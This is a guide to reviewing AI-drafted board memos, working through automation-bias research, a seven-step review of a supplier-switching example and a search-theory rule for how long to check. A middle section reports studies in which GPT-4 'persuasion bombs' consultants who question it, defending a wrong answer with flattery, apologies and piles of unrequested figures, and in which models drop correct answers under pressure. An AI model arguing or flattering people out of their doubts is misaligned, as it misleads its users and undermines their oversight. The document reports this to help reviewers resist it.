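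This is a good argument for having a sceptic among the reviewers, but the experiment's design favoured sceptics. Only the last seven tables counted, and four of them contained errors, so a participant who rejected every figure would have scored 57%, compared with the actual average of about 67%. If only one figure in twenty were wrong, the sceptics' habit of rejecting more figures would cause far more mistakes than it prevented. A company with a fairly reliable system needs reviewers who check carefully rather than reviewers who distrust the system in general.

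Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter a correction whenever they rejected a figure. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. The paper's summary emphasises the missed errors, but overall accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and a fuller analysis found no reliable difference. A form that requires a corrected estimate with every objection will probably reduce both correct and mistaken objections, which makes it a bad choice when a missed error could cost €50 million and a false alarm wastes an hour.

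A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, but it was only £0.75. The larger incentives in the BCG experiment didn't stop consultants from accepting wrong advice either. Incentives can make people try harder, but they don't indicate where the errors are. Participants spent about the same time on wrong figures as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), so the errors don't seem to have made them hesitate. Those who took longer over the whole task caught somewhat more errors but also raised more false alarms.

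A Wharton business school study found much higher acceptance. According to Sneider's *AI-Augmented Executive Decision-Making* (2026), the study tested 1,372 people over about 10,000 trials, and AI users followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. They also became more confident, although half of the AI's answers were deliberately wrong. Sneider applies the 80% figure to "decision-makers", but it describes AI users in general and may not hold for executives.

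### People who know the work

Training and experience seem to help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer.

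In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Both figures include rounds in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public.

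Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. This figure is doubtful because only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so 45% would mean that hardly anybody followed it. They say they counted only rounds where the advice contradicted the first answer, but their totals are close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. They may therefore have counted people whose first answer was already correct as rejecting the advice.

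The cadets were already much better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. The cadets still resisted wrong advice better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex and knowledge of AI. But cadets differ from other young people in more ways than these, so military training is a plausible but unproven explanation.

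The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether an AI system or a person, had been extensively tested as when testing was still under way. The amount of testing made almost no difference to the public. Reviewers can take a drafting system's track record into account, as the cadets did, only if the company tells them how the system has performed so far.

Experienced specialists still accept some wrong advice in their daily work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

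The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that one type of genetic test requires. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right the first time followed the AI to the wrong side. Earlier medical studies found between 6% and 11%. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher. But some of the 38 changes might have happened without any AI, because people who estimate the same image twice don't always give the same answer.

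The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average, reducing their typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. But when experts followed the AI across the 25% threshold, 38 changes were for the worse and 29 for the better. Executive decisions usually have a similar threshold, such as the 8-point reduction in risk that would justify switching suppliers, so an AI system can improve most estimates and still move a few across the threshold in the wrong direction.

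A ten-second limit made these mistakes larger but not more frequent. The average error in the affected cases was 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. The experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure, almost as much as their own. More experienced experts relied on it less. A finance chief preparing for a board meeting faces a different kind of pressure, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

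Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) make the best case that the problem is smaller than many experiments suggest. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, they count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Others used experts on tasks outside their jobs. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did their own kind of work, which included all four that found none.

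Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that many participants accepted wrong advice because they had no reason to examine it properly. This is convincing for online workers who earn more by finishing sooner, but it doesn't explain the BCG result, where the task resembled the consultants' normal work and affected their bonuses. The studies also differ in many other ways, and small studies can easily miss a modest bias. Risk memos consist largely of predictions, and Ziadeh and Knoche note that most of the studies that found bias also involved predictions, which are harder to check than statements about the present.

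Most of these experiments test commission errors, but experts are also prone to omission errors. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), domain experts labelled passages of text, and some of the experts received suggestions from software. Where the software made no suggestion, the typical expert who used it labelled 58% of passages, compared with 74% for experts who worked without it. The software was much simpler than a current LLM, but there is little reason to think a more capable system would make people look harder for what it left out. If the supplier memo doesn't mention a second supplier, even an experienced buyer may be less likely to think of one than if they had worked without the memo.

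### What executives say about their trust

Surveys suggest that senior people are more inclined to trust AI than their staff are. In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports that 32.8% of the 503 executives and 34.8% of the 1,547 managers trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of employees who manage nobody. The small difference between executives and managers could be due to chance, but both groups differ from other employees by more than chance would explain.

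Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, suggests that executives mostly need summaries, which AI does well, while other employees need exact answers to particular problems and so see more of its failures. If he is right, executives trust AI more partly because they see it fail less often. The survey left out people who don't use AI at work, so the share among all executives may be lower.

In a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries for the software company SAS, about three-quarters trusted generative AI and 66% trusted AI agents, according to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026). Sneider cites a January 2026 survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which 41% of chief executives and finance chiefs reported above-average trust in AI's output. These results differ from Charter's but don't contradict them, because the surveys used different questions.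 An executive could trust AI in general without trusting it over their own judgement.

None of the surveys measured what executives do with a wrong recommendation, and people's stated trust in AI does not reliably predict how they act. One expert in the 2021 labelling study thought 95% of the software's labels were correct but accepted only about 80% of them. The West Point cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but less likely to believe AI is more accurate than people, and they followed wrong advice less often. Within each group, however, a person's general trust in AI did not predict whether they followed its advice.

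In the annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants who liked AI missed more errors. Together with Charter's figures, this gives a company some reason to worry about the executives who approve its plans, but not enough to judge any individual executive by a survey answer.

### Which group executives resemble

The table compares the experiments that used wrong advice and gave enough detail to relate them to an executive who reads a finished memo.

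| Group | How often wrong advice got through | How an executive's position differs |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants with GPT-4 (BCG) | It led about 14 to 25 in 100 away from the right answer | More experience, but less time with the original documents |
| Online workers (Beck and colleagues) | They missed 18% of slips such as wrong digits and 69% of breaches of the rules | A real stake in the result, but far fewer errors to keep them alert |
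| The public (Kahn and colleagues) | About 18% | Much more time, but usually no answer of their own beforehand |
| Cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | About 8% | The same, and no training on the exact task |
| Pathology experts (Rosbach and colleagues) | At least 7% | Only part of the memo is in their field |

An executive is an expert on only some parts of a memo. The finance chief can probably tell whether €4 million is a realistic cost for switching suppliers, but may have no idea how a statistical model arrived at 18%, or whether the contract allows the company to leave within 60 days. The finance chief resembles a pathologist looking at a tissue sample when judging the switching cost, but is more like the online workers who didn't fully understand the rules when judging the other two points. Because the company acts on the whole memo, an error in the part the reader understands least can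 do as much damage as any other.

The lower figures in the table probably understate how often executives accept wrong advice. The cadets and pathology experts had answered before they saw the AI's answer, so they had a position to defend. An executive typically reads the memo without first making an estimate. Pathologists also see similar images every working day, whereas an executive may decide on a major supplier once in several years. If the company leaves the supplier, the executive may never find out whether the 18% was reasonable.

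Executives have a real stake in the outcome, which should make them more careful than online workers. That care will help most when they have the documents and knowledge to check advice they doubt. The consultants had both, along with a financial incentive, and many still followed GPT-4's wrong advice, so care alone isn't enough when the AI's reasons are persuasive.

Wrong advice was also far more common in these experiments than it should be in a company. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the faults in a better AI system. Suppose a system produces 20 faulty drafts in 100 and reviewers catch 80% of them, so four get through. If a new model produces only five faulty drafts in 100 but reviewers catch just 40% of them,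 three get through. The company is slightly better off, although its reviewers now stop two faulty drafts instead of 16.

None of the experiments tested executives on a finished board memo, so any estimate for them is rough. A company might reasonably expect executives to miss about one in ten faults in their own field if they have time to read properly. It should plan on them missing more than half of the faults outside their field unless someone who knows the subject checks that part of the memo.

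## Carrying out the review step by step

In the seven steps below, the reviewer forms their own view of the decision before turning to the memo's text. The more natural approach, reading the memo from top to bottom and marking whatever looks wrong, catches spelling mistakes, but the reviewer then starts from the memo's figures and considers only its options. None of the experiments described here tested the whole sequence. Some tested a single step, and the other steps are included mainly because of the kind of fault they can find.

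### Step 1: Write down a view before reading the memo

The reviewer receives the question and the basic facts, but not the draft, and writes half a page. They state which course they would choose, give rough figures as ranges, list other options worth considering, and explain what would change their mind. Someone else should hold back the draft until the reviewer has finished writing, because few people will leave a document unread once they have it.

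This is meant to keep the reviewer from anchoring on the memo's figures. Researchers call this kind of device a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. Doctors used such devices earlier, for example by deliberately pausing before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to advice from AI in *To Trust or to Think*.

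The study's 199 participants, from a website for small paid tasks, looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI system picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it.

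When the advice was wrong, participants who saw it immediately picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time. The forcing designs raised this to 27%, but people without any AI managed 49%. Forcing therefore reversed a little under half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice. Across all questions combined, the forcing designs made almost no difference (57% against 56%), so those participants probably used the good advice slightly less. That trade-off is reasonable when a wrong approval could cost €50 million, but not for a packaging order.

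The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is better evidence for making people pause than for having them write an answer down. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. A written page also preserves the options the reviewer thought of before the memo narrowed the choice.

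The forcing designs seem to reduce goodwill only modestly. Participants who liked and trusted the system less tended to do better when its advice was wrong, which the researchers describe as a trade-off. But when asked whether they would like to use the system often, participants rated the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 on average and the simple designs 3.78, which is not a significant difference. The session took about 15 minutes, though, and a finance chief who has to write a page before every memo may be less patient.

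The benefit was also uneven. Participants who enjoy demanding thinking and those who enjoy it less both got better at spotting the ingredient, but only the first group improved significantly on the whole task, from 2% to 11% fully correct when the advice was wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a less encouraging experiment, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly among people who enjoy demanding thinking less. Judging a supplier's chance of failure is more like judging a patient's risk of violence than like choosing an ingredient, because neither answer can be seen in a picture. A company should therefore start the review with this step, which takes little effort, but not rely on it alone.

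In the supplier example, before opening the memo, the reviewer writes that they would probably keep the present supplier and add a second one. They put the chance of failure at 5% to 10%, because the supplier has delivered on time all year. They then open the memo and see an estimate of 18%. The gap shows them where to look, though it doesn't prove the memo wrong, since their own range is only a guess. Reviewers can become attached to their first answer, so nobody should judge them by whether it matches the final decision.

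### Step 2: Restate the decision and the company's aim

The reviewer now reads the memo and writes one sentence on what the approver has to decide and another on what the company wants to achieve. This helps the reviewer notice when a plan meets a target but doesn't serve the target's purpose. The reviewer needs the executive's original question for this step, which in this example was how to end the company's exposure to the supplier.

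That question assumes that leaving is the goal, but the company's aim is to keep its plants supplied at a reasonable cost, which it might achieve without leaving. The contract expires in 18 months, and the company will choose a supplier again then anyway. The decision is therefore whether to leave now or let the contract run, and the relevant chance of failure is the one over those 18 months.

Next, the reviewer lists what would have to be true for the advice to be right. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind of question from the summer of 2025. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five office tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant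 steps.

One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". People who looked for assumptions accepted significantly fewer faulty plans than people who considered what might change, but they did not do significantly better than people who only clicked "Proceed". The summary's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than the result supports.

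A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gave the opposite result: looking for assumptions cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with no question at all. But it also reversed the results for the tasks, making the plans with errors look easier to judge than the plans without. The researchers may have coded accurate answers as inaccurate in that analysis. If so, it supports looking for assumptions, but until they clarify this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

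Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, although it had the worst results. A company that chooses review questions by asking reviewers which ones they like could easily pick the wrong ones. Asking both questions brought no clear benefit, so a short list is probably better than a long one.

The list for the supplier memo has four assumptions: that the present supplier's chance of failing is 18%, that the new supplier is much safer, that it can take over the whole volume within 60 days, and that no cheaper measure would reduce the loss. The memo gives a figure for only the first.

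### Step 3: Trace the figures that carry the conclusion

A memo may contain fifty figures, but usually only a few of them could reverse the advice. To find them, the reviewer works out how much each figure would have to change to do so. The supplier memo compares an expected loss of €9 million with a switching cost of €4 million. Its advice would reverse if the chance of failure were below 8%, the loss from a failure were below about €22 million, or the switching cost were above €9 million.

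All three figures have the same margin for error, so the reviewer starts with the least certain one, the 18%. It is a forecast, and forecasts are more often wrong by a factor of two. For the other two figures, the purchasing department has quotes for the switching costs, which already account for the new supplier's lower prices, and the plant manager can say whether a stoppage would cost about €50 million.

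The reviewer opens the source behind the 18%. A statistical model produced it from the supplier's accounts for last year. Since then the supplier has sold a loss-making division and repaid much of its debt. The risk department runs the same model on the latest accounts, and the estimated chance of failure over the 18 months is now 6%.

The expected loss is therefore 6% of €50 million, or €3 million. Switching costs €4 million, so the advice reverses, since the switch would not be worthwhile even if the new supplier could never fail. The reviewer also asks for the same calculation for the new supplier, which the memo left out, and gets 4%. On these figures, the company would spend €4 million to reduce its expected loss by €1 million.

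Tracing a figure to its source works only if it is fairly easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A drafting system that prints a paragraph of reasons next to the 18% will help much less than one that prints "supplier's accounts for last year, page 12". In this case, the date alone would have raised the question. A company can require a source like this for every figure in a draft, and a reviewer can return a memo that lacks them.

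### Questioning the system in the same chat

It would be quicker to ask the system that wrote the memo whether it is sure about the 18%. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied such checks in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, they followed 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers to a case about which clothing brand to invest in. The case closely resembled the one in the earlier BCG experiment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

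When consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 typically repeated it with more force, in three stages. At first it added supporting statistics and other information. If the consultants pressed further, its replies offered apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and openness, but kept the same conclusion. If they still had doubts, it combined a growing range of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user. By then the exchange looked more like a sales pitch than joint problem-solving. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

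They sorted the tactics under the three headings of classical rhetoric. The last column of the table shows what each might look like if the reviewer challenged the 18%.

| Appeal | What GPT-4 did | What it might look like for the supplier memo |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility (ethos) | Apologised for errors but treated them as minor, displayed its calculations, or blamed missing data on the user | An apology for a rounding error, followed by the same recommendation |
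| Logic (logos) | Added comparisons and precise-looking figures, and reframed the analysis to support its conclusion | A new table that scores twelve suppliers to one decimal place |
| Emotion (pathos) | Agreed with the user, copied their wording and wrote of "we" | Praise for the reviewer's caution and a promise that "we" can secure the supply |

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* emphasises the amount of unrequested data and analysis. This is probably the most practical danger for a reviewer. A reviewer who asks about one figure gets ten more to check, while the source of the first is still unknown. Randazzo told Walsh that people may accept the answer because it has convinced them or because it has worn them down.

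Accounts differ on the number of consultants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. The most likely explanation is that 244 took part and 72 of them tried to validate the answers.

Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, objects mainly that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the case may have no correct answer. If it has none, GPT-4 may have been defending a reasonable position, as a business student might against a professor. The second objection is weaker if the case was the same as in the earlier experiment, where most consultants without AI chose the brand that the researchers had in mind. Their choice suggests that the evidence supported that brand, though it doesn't prove the answer right.

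The researchers analysed conversations, and Walsh reports no comparison with consultants who checked the answer in some other way. The study is therefore good evidence of how GPT-4 replied, but not of how many people accepted a wrong answer because of those replies. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, goes too far in concluding that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", because the consultants checked GPT-4 by arguing with it, while a reviewer can open the supplier's accounts instead.

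Tests on newer models show a different weakness. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and then asked, "Are you sure?" GPT-5.2 fell from 133 correct answers to 67, while the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed about the same. The models corrected few wrong answers when challenged, so a reviewer who asked this question would have gained little from the two steady models and lost about half of GPT-5.2's correct answers.

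*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) tested longer arguments that contained no evidence against the claim in dispute. Older models such as GPT-4o usually gave in to the first or second kind of pressure. Some flagship models from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted at first, but all of them gave in when the researchers kept going. GPT-5.2 resisted at first here but collapsed in the other test, possibly because a model changes a basic belief less readily than its answer to a hard puzzle. An estimate of a supplier's chance of failure is more like the answer to a puzzle.

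The same model can both stick to an earlier answer it can see and give way too easily to criticism. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, had models choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice supposedly from another model and let them answer again. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. But the models also gave more weight to advice that contradicted them than probability theory would justify. How the two tendencies balance out depends on the model and the wording, and neither is related to the supplier's finances.

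For the same reason, a reviewer can't learn much about the 18% from whether the system defends it or backs down. Asking which file the figure came from is still useful, because the reviewer can then open the file. The persuasion study likewise recommends checking facts outside the chat and asking for neutral, academic answers. *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, by Ferrazzi and Smith, lists some warning signs, including replies that get longer under scrutiny and reassurance that appears just after an objection.

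A fresh session with the same model is a somewhat better check. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model look for them. In a fresh session it found 27% of the errors, and 32% of its objections matched a planted error. A second review in the original session found 23%, and only 21% of the objections matched. But a single review in the original session did about as well as the fresh one, so the results are stronger evidence against asking repeatedly in the same chat than against asking once. The experiment was small and run by one person, who later had to exclude a set of results because its origin was uncertain.

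### Step 4: List the options the memo leaves out

The reviewer looks for missing options by comparing the memo with the page from Step 1 and with the four standard responses to a risk. The supplier memo omits options such as extra stock and a second supplier, either of which would reduce the loss if the current supplier failed.

This step is best done by a person. In Song's experiment, the fresh session found 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the omissions and 13% of the errors that depended on where and how people would use the text. A model that receives only the memo is very unlikely to account for the empty warehouse the company owns next to the plant.

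The reviewer then asks the buyer and the plant manager for rough figures. Extra stock would cost €0.8 million over the 18 months and reduce the loss from a failure to €30 million. Giving a second supplier 40% of the volume would cost €0.9 million and reduce the loss from the present supplier's failure to €20 million. The second supplier would be the cheaper one from the memo, which has a 4% chance of failing. Its failure would cost €10 million because the present supplier would still deliver the other 60%.

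| Option | Cost | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the memo | €4.0 million | 4% of €50 million = €2.0 million | €6.0 million |
| Keep the present supplier and change nothing | None | 6% of €50 million = €3.0 million | €3.0 million |
| Hold extra stock | €0.8 million | 6% of €30 million = €1.8 million | €2.6 million |
| Add a second supplier | €0.9 million | 6% of €20 million + 4% of €10 million = €1.6 million | €2.5 million |

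The last three totals are too close to rank using rough estimates. But the memo's plan costs at least twice as much as any of them, and it would still cost more even if the figures were quite far off. The total for the second supplier leaves out the small chance that both suppliers fail, which would matter more if they depended on the same source of raw material. The reviewer should ask the buyer whether they do.

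### Step 5: Compare the plan with risk appetite, contracts and law

A plan can have the best expected value and still be one the company isn't allowed to carry out. In this step, the reviewer reads the plan against the company's written limits. They need the actual texts because people easily miss breaches of rules they don't know well, as the online workers did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

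The board's risk appetite statement limits any single supplier to 70% of any part that the plants cannot run without. Moving all the volume to one supplier breaches this limit, however cheap or safe that supplier is. The memo does not refer to the statement, which may be missing from the documents that the drafting system searches. The reviewer should find out, because if it is missing, the next memo would have the same gap.

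The present arrangement also breaches the limit, because the company signed the contract before the board adopted the statement. So the reviewer can't reject the memo and leave things as they are. Extra stock would make a failure less costly but would not end the dependence on one supplier. Of the options in the table, only a second supplier brings the company within the limit. If the executives prefer another option, they would need the board to approve an exception.

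The reviewer next reads the contract. It allows the company to leave with 60 days' notice, as the memo says, but it also requires the company to buy at least half of its volume from the present supplier while the contract runs. This would allow a 60:40 split but not a 40:60 one. The reviewer would have missed this by checking only the clause that the memo relies on, so it helps to read the contract with the alternatives in mind. The legal department finds no law that prevents any of the options.

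Reviewers with little time can do this step earlier, because a clear breach may settle the matter before anyone recalculates anything. Stopping there would be a mistake, because a reviewer who reported only the breach might get back a corrected memo that splits the volume between two new suppliers and still relies on the 18%.

### Step 6: Have the strongest opposite case made

By now the reviewer has probably reached a conclusion and begun to interpret everything as support for it. Someone should therefore argue against that conclusion, which may now differ from the memo's. In the example, the reviewer favours keeping the present supplier, so this person should argue for leaving.

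The best advocate is often someone who would gain from the other outcome, which here could be the buyer who found the new supplier. The company can also give the documents to an AI system in a fresh session, without the memo or the reviewer's notes, and ask for the best case for leaving the current supplier. Since an LLM can argue either side persuasively, the reviewer should use its answer only to find facts they hadn't considered and can check.

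A different model may help find errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared pairs of reviews using the same planted errors. Two fresh-session reviews by the model that wrote the text found 43% of the errors, while one such review and one by another company's model found 57%. But that was not significantly more than two reviews by the other company's best model found, so the improvement may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. A small, cheap model from another company did no better than the original one. Even the best of these pairs missed more than 40% of the errors, so they can't replace the human reviewer.

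In the example, the buyer points out that the sale of the loss-making division was a one-off that made the supplier's accounts look healthier than its business. The reviewer can check this. The risk department removes the sale proceeds and reruns the model, and the estimated chance of failure rises from 6% to 9%.

At 9%, the expected loss is €4.5 million, again above the €4 million cost of switching. But the new supplier has a 4% chance of failing, so switching would lower the chance of a €50 million loss by only five percentage points. That reduction is worth €2.5 million, which is less than the cost of switching. The present supplier's chance of failing would have to exceed 12% to justify the cost, and the buyer knows of nothing that would raise it that high. Considering the opposite case has changed a figure but not the conclusion, and the reviewer can now tell the approver how high the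 present supplier's risk of failure would have to be before switching made sense.

### Step 7: Record the decision and the reasons

The reviewer writes a short note for the approver, who adds the decision and the reasons for it. It should start with whether the recommendation holds, because an approver may not read further. For the supplier memo, it could look like this:

> The evidence does not support the recommendation. The 18% comes from last year's accounts. The latest accounts give 6%, so the expected loss is €3 million, below the €4 million cost of switching. Without the one-off sale the figure is 9%, and switching still does not pay. The memo leaves out extra stock and a second supplier. Relying on one supplier breaches the board's 70% limit, and our present contract does too. I read the contract, both sets of accounts and the risk appetite statement. I did not recalculate the €50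 million, but the plant manager finds it plausible.

The last sentence matters as much as the rest because it stops the approver from assuming that somebody has checked everything. The page from Step 1 should go into the file unedited. It shows where the review changed the reviewer's mind, and after twenty or thirty reviews the company can see whether its reviewers' first views tend to be any good.

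### What a proofreader would have missed

A proofreader would have passed the supplier memo, because its spelling and multiplication are correct and its sentences are clear. The table shows the step at which the reviewer found each fault.

| Fault | Step that finds it | Why a proofreader would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The executive's question assumes that leaving is the goal | 2 | The question doesn't appear in the memo |
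| The 18% is out of date | 3, after the page from Step 1 raises a doubt | 18% of €50 million really is €9 million |
| There is no figure for the new supplier's chance of failing | 2 and 3 | The text reads as complete without it |
| Extra stock and a second supplier are missing | 1 and 4 | No sentence in the memo is wrong |
| Relying on one supplier breaches the board's limit | 5 | The limit is in another document |

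A fact-checker might have missed the most expensive fault too. The supplier did publish the accounts behind the 18%, and the model did produce that figure from them, so someone who checks only whether the source supports the figure would approve it. The reviewer also has to ask whether those accounts are still the right source for a decision the company is making today.

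## How much checking to do, and when to add a second reviewer

A seven-step review can take twenty minutes or a week. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop. The paper treats checking as a search for an error that may or may not be in the draft, and weighs each further minute of checking against the damage it is likely to prevent. The formulas come from search theory, which B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

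### When to stop checking

The rule needs four estimates. The last column gives invented figures for a memo to the board, with all effort and losses measured in minutes of working time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Board memo |
|---|---|---|
| q | Error rate: the share of drafts that contain an error that matters | 10% |
| κ (kappa) | The average time it takes to find an error that is there | 20 minutes |
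| R | The cost of repairing an error the reviewer has found | 60 minutes |
| c | The cost of an escaped error, which the company has to deal with later | 6,000 minutes (100 hours) |

The reviewer chooses V, the number of minutes to spend checking. Lijo assumes that the chance of finding a hidden error in the next minute stays the same however long the reviewer has been checking. The chance that an existing error is still hidden after V minutes is then e^(−V/κ), where e is about 2.718. If κ is 20 minutes, 37% of errors are still hidden after 20 minutes, 14% after 40 minutes and 5% after an hour.

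A share q of the drafts has an error before review. The escape rate, the share of all drafts that still have an error after review, is therefore q × e^(−V/κ).

Suppose the reviewer is considering one more minute. The chance of finding an error in that minute is about the current escape rate divided by κ. Finding it saves c − R, because the company pays for a repair instead of the later damage. The extra minute is worth spending as long as

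escape rate × (c − R) / κ > 1.

So the reviewer should stop once the escape rate has fallen to κ/(c − R). Lijo calls this threshold q†. Setting q × e^(−V/κ) equal to q† and solving for V gives the best checking time:

V = κ × ln(q/q†),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If q is already below q†, the best checking time is zero, since even the first minute costs more than it is likely to save.

For the board memo, q† is 20/5,940, or about 0.34%. The best checking time is 20 × ln(10%/0.34%), or about 68 minutes. The table compares this with three other choices. The total is the sum of the checking time, the expected repairs and the expected cost of escaped errors.

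| Checking time | Escape rate | Expected repairs | Expected later cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 minutes | 600 minutes | 600 minutes |
| 22 minutes | 3.4% | 4 minutes | 202 minutes | 228 minutes |
| 68 minutes | 0.34% | 6 minutes | 20 minutes | 94 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 0.02% | 6 minutes | 1 minute | 127 minutes |

A review of 50 to 90 minutes keeps the total within about 11 minutes of its lowest value, which occurs at 68 minutes, so rough estimates of the four inputs are good enough.

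### The cost of trusting the system too much

The second row of the table shows what happens when a reviewer believes q is 1% but it is really 10%. The formula then gives a checking time of 22 minutes. The reviewer finishes about 48 minutes sooner than with the correct q, including time saved on repairs, but lets through 3.4% of memos with an error instead of 0.34%. The extra errors leave the company with a net loss equivalent to about 134 minutes per memo.

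Lijo calls the two ways of counting the stopwatch view and the ledger view. In the stopwatch view, the trusting reviewer looks more productive. A manager who measures only review speed will therefore reward the wrong person, particularly if the missed errors turn up months later in another department.

The same accounting applies to the BCG experiment in which GPT-4 misled consultants about which brand to choose. Consultants who had GPT-4 and a short course finished in 26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7 minutes for those without AI, but they were 24.5 percentage points less likely to be right. Lijo calculates that the time saved was worth it only if the company could undo a wrong answer with less than about 47 minutes of work, which is rarely possible for an investment decision.

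Trusting the system too little does much less harm than trusting it too much. A reviewer who wrongly believed that every board memo contained an error would check for 114 minutes and lose only about 28 minutes compared with the best choice. When nobody knows the error rate, it is better to assume a high one.

### Why a better model makes review faster but not safer

Suppose the company buys a better drafting system that cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%. The best checking time drops from 68 minutes to 22, but the escape rate stays at 0.34%.

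This follows from the stopping rule. The threshold κ/(c − R) doesn't contain q, so the reviewer stops at the same remaining risk whatever the quality of the draft. A better draft starts closer to that point, so the company's entire gain is time saved on review.

It also means the catch rate should fall as errors become rarer. This reviewer catches about 97% of errors when the error rate is 10%, but only about 66% when it is 1%. Reviewers who catch a smaller share of errors after an upgrade may have become careless or may be spending their time sensibly, so the escape rate is the better figure to watch.

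Safety improves only when the error rate falls below a threshold, q†, which is 0.34% for the board memo. Below it, checking is no longer worthwhile, and the escape rate equals the system's error rate. But a company can't determine its error rate from a benchmark. According to Lijo, to be 95% confident that it can stop checking, it would have to check about 3/q† drafts of the same kind and find no errors. That is about 890 board memos. A company that produces one a week would need 17 years, and the supplier would replace the model long before then.

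Making errors easier to find is a more practical way to make review safer. If the memo cites the source document and page number for every figure, κ might fall from 20 minutes to 5. The best checking time would then be about 24 minutes and the escape rate 0.08%, so the review would be faster and safer. On these figures, the company gains more from a drafting system that cites its sources properly than from one that makes a tenth as many errors, unless the more accurate system is good enough to need no checking.

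All of this assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate and responds to it correctly. When the AI system improves, a real reviewer may cut checking time by more than the improvement justifies, and more errors then go undetected than before.

### A test with AI reviewers and company filings

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs with the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for the quarter to June 2026. The figures came from company filings made after the models' training data were collected. Lijo put one wrong figure into some drafts, such as one from an earlier period or another company. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed the drafts and could look up lines of the filings one at a time. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error it missed as 10 hours.

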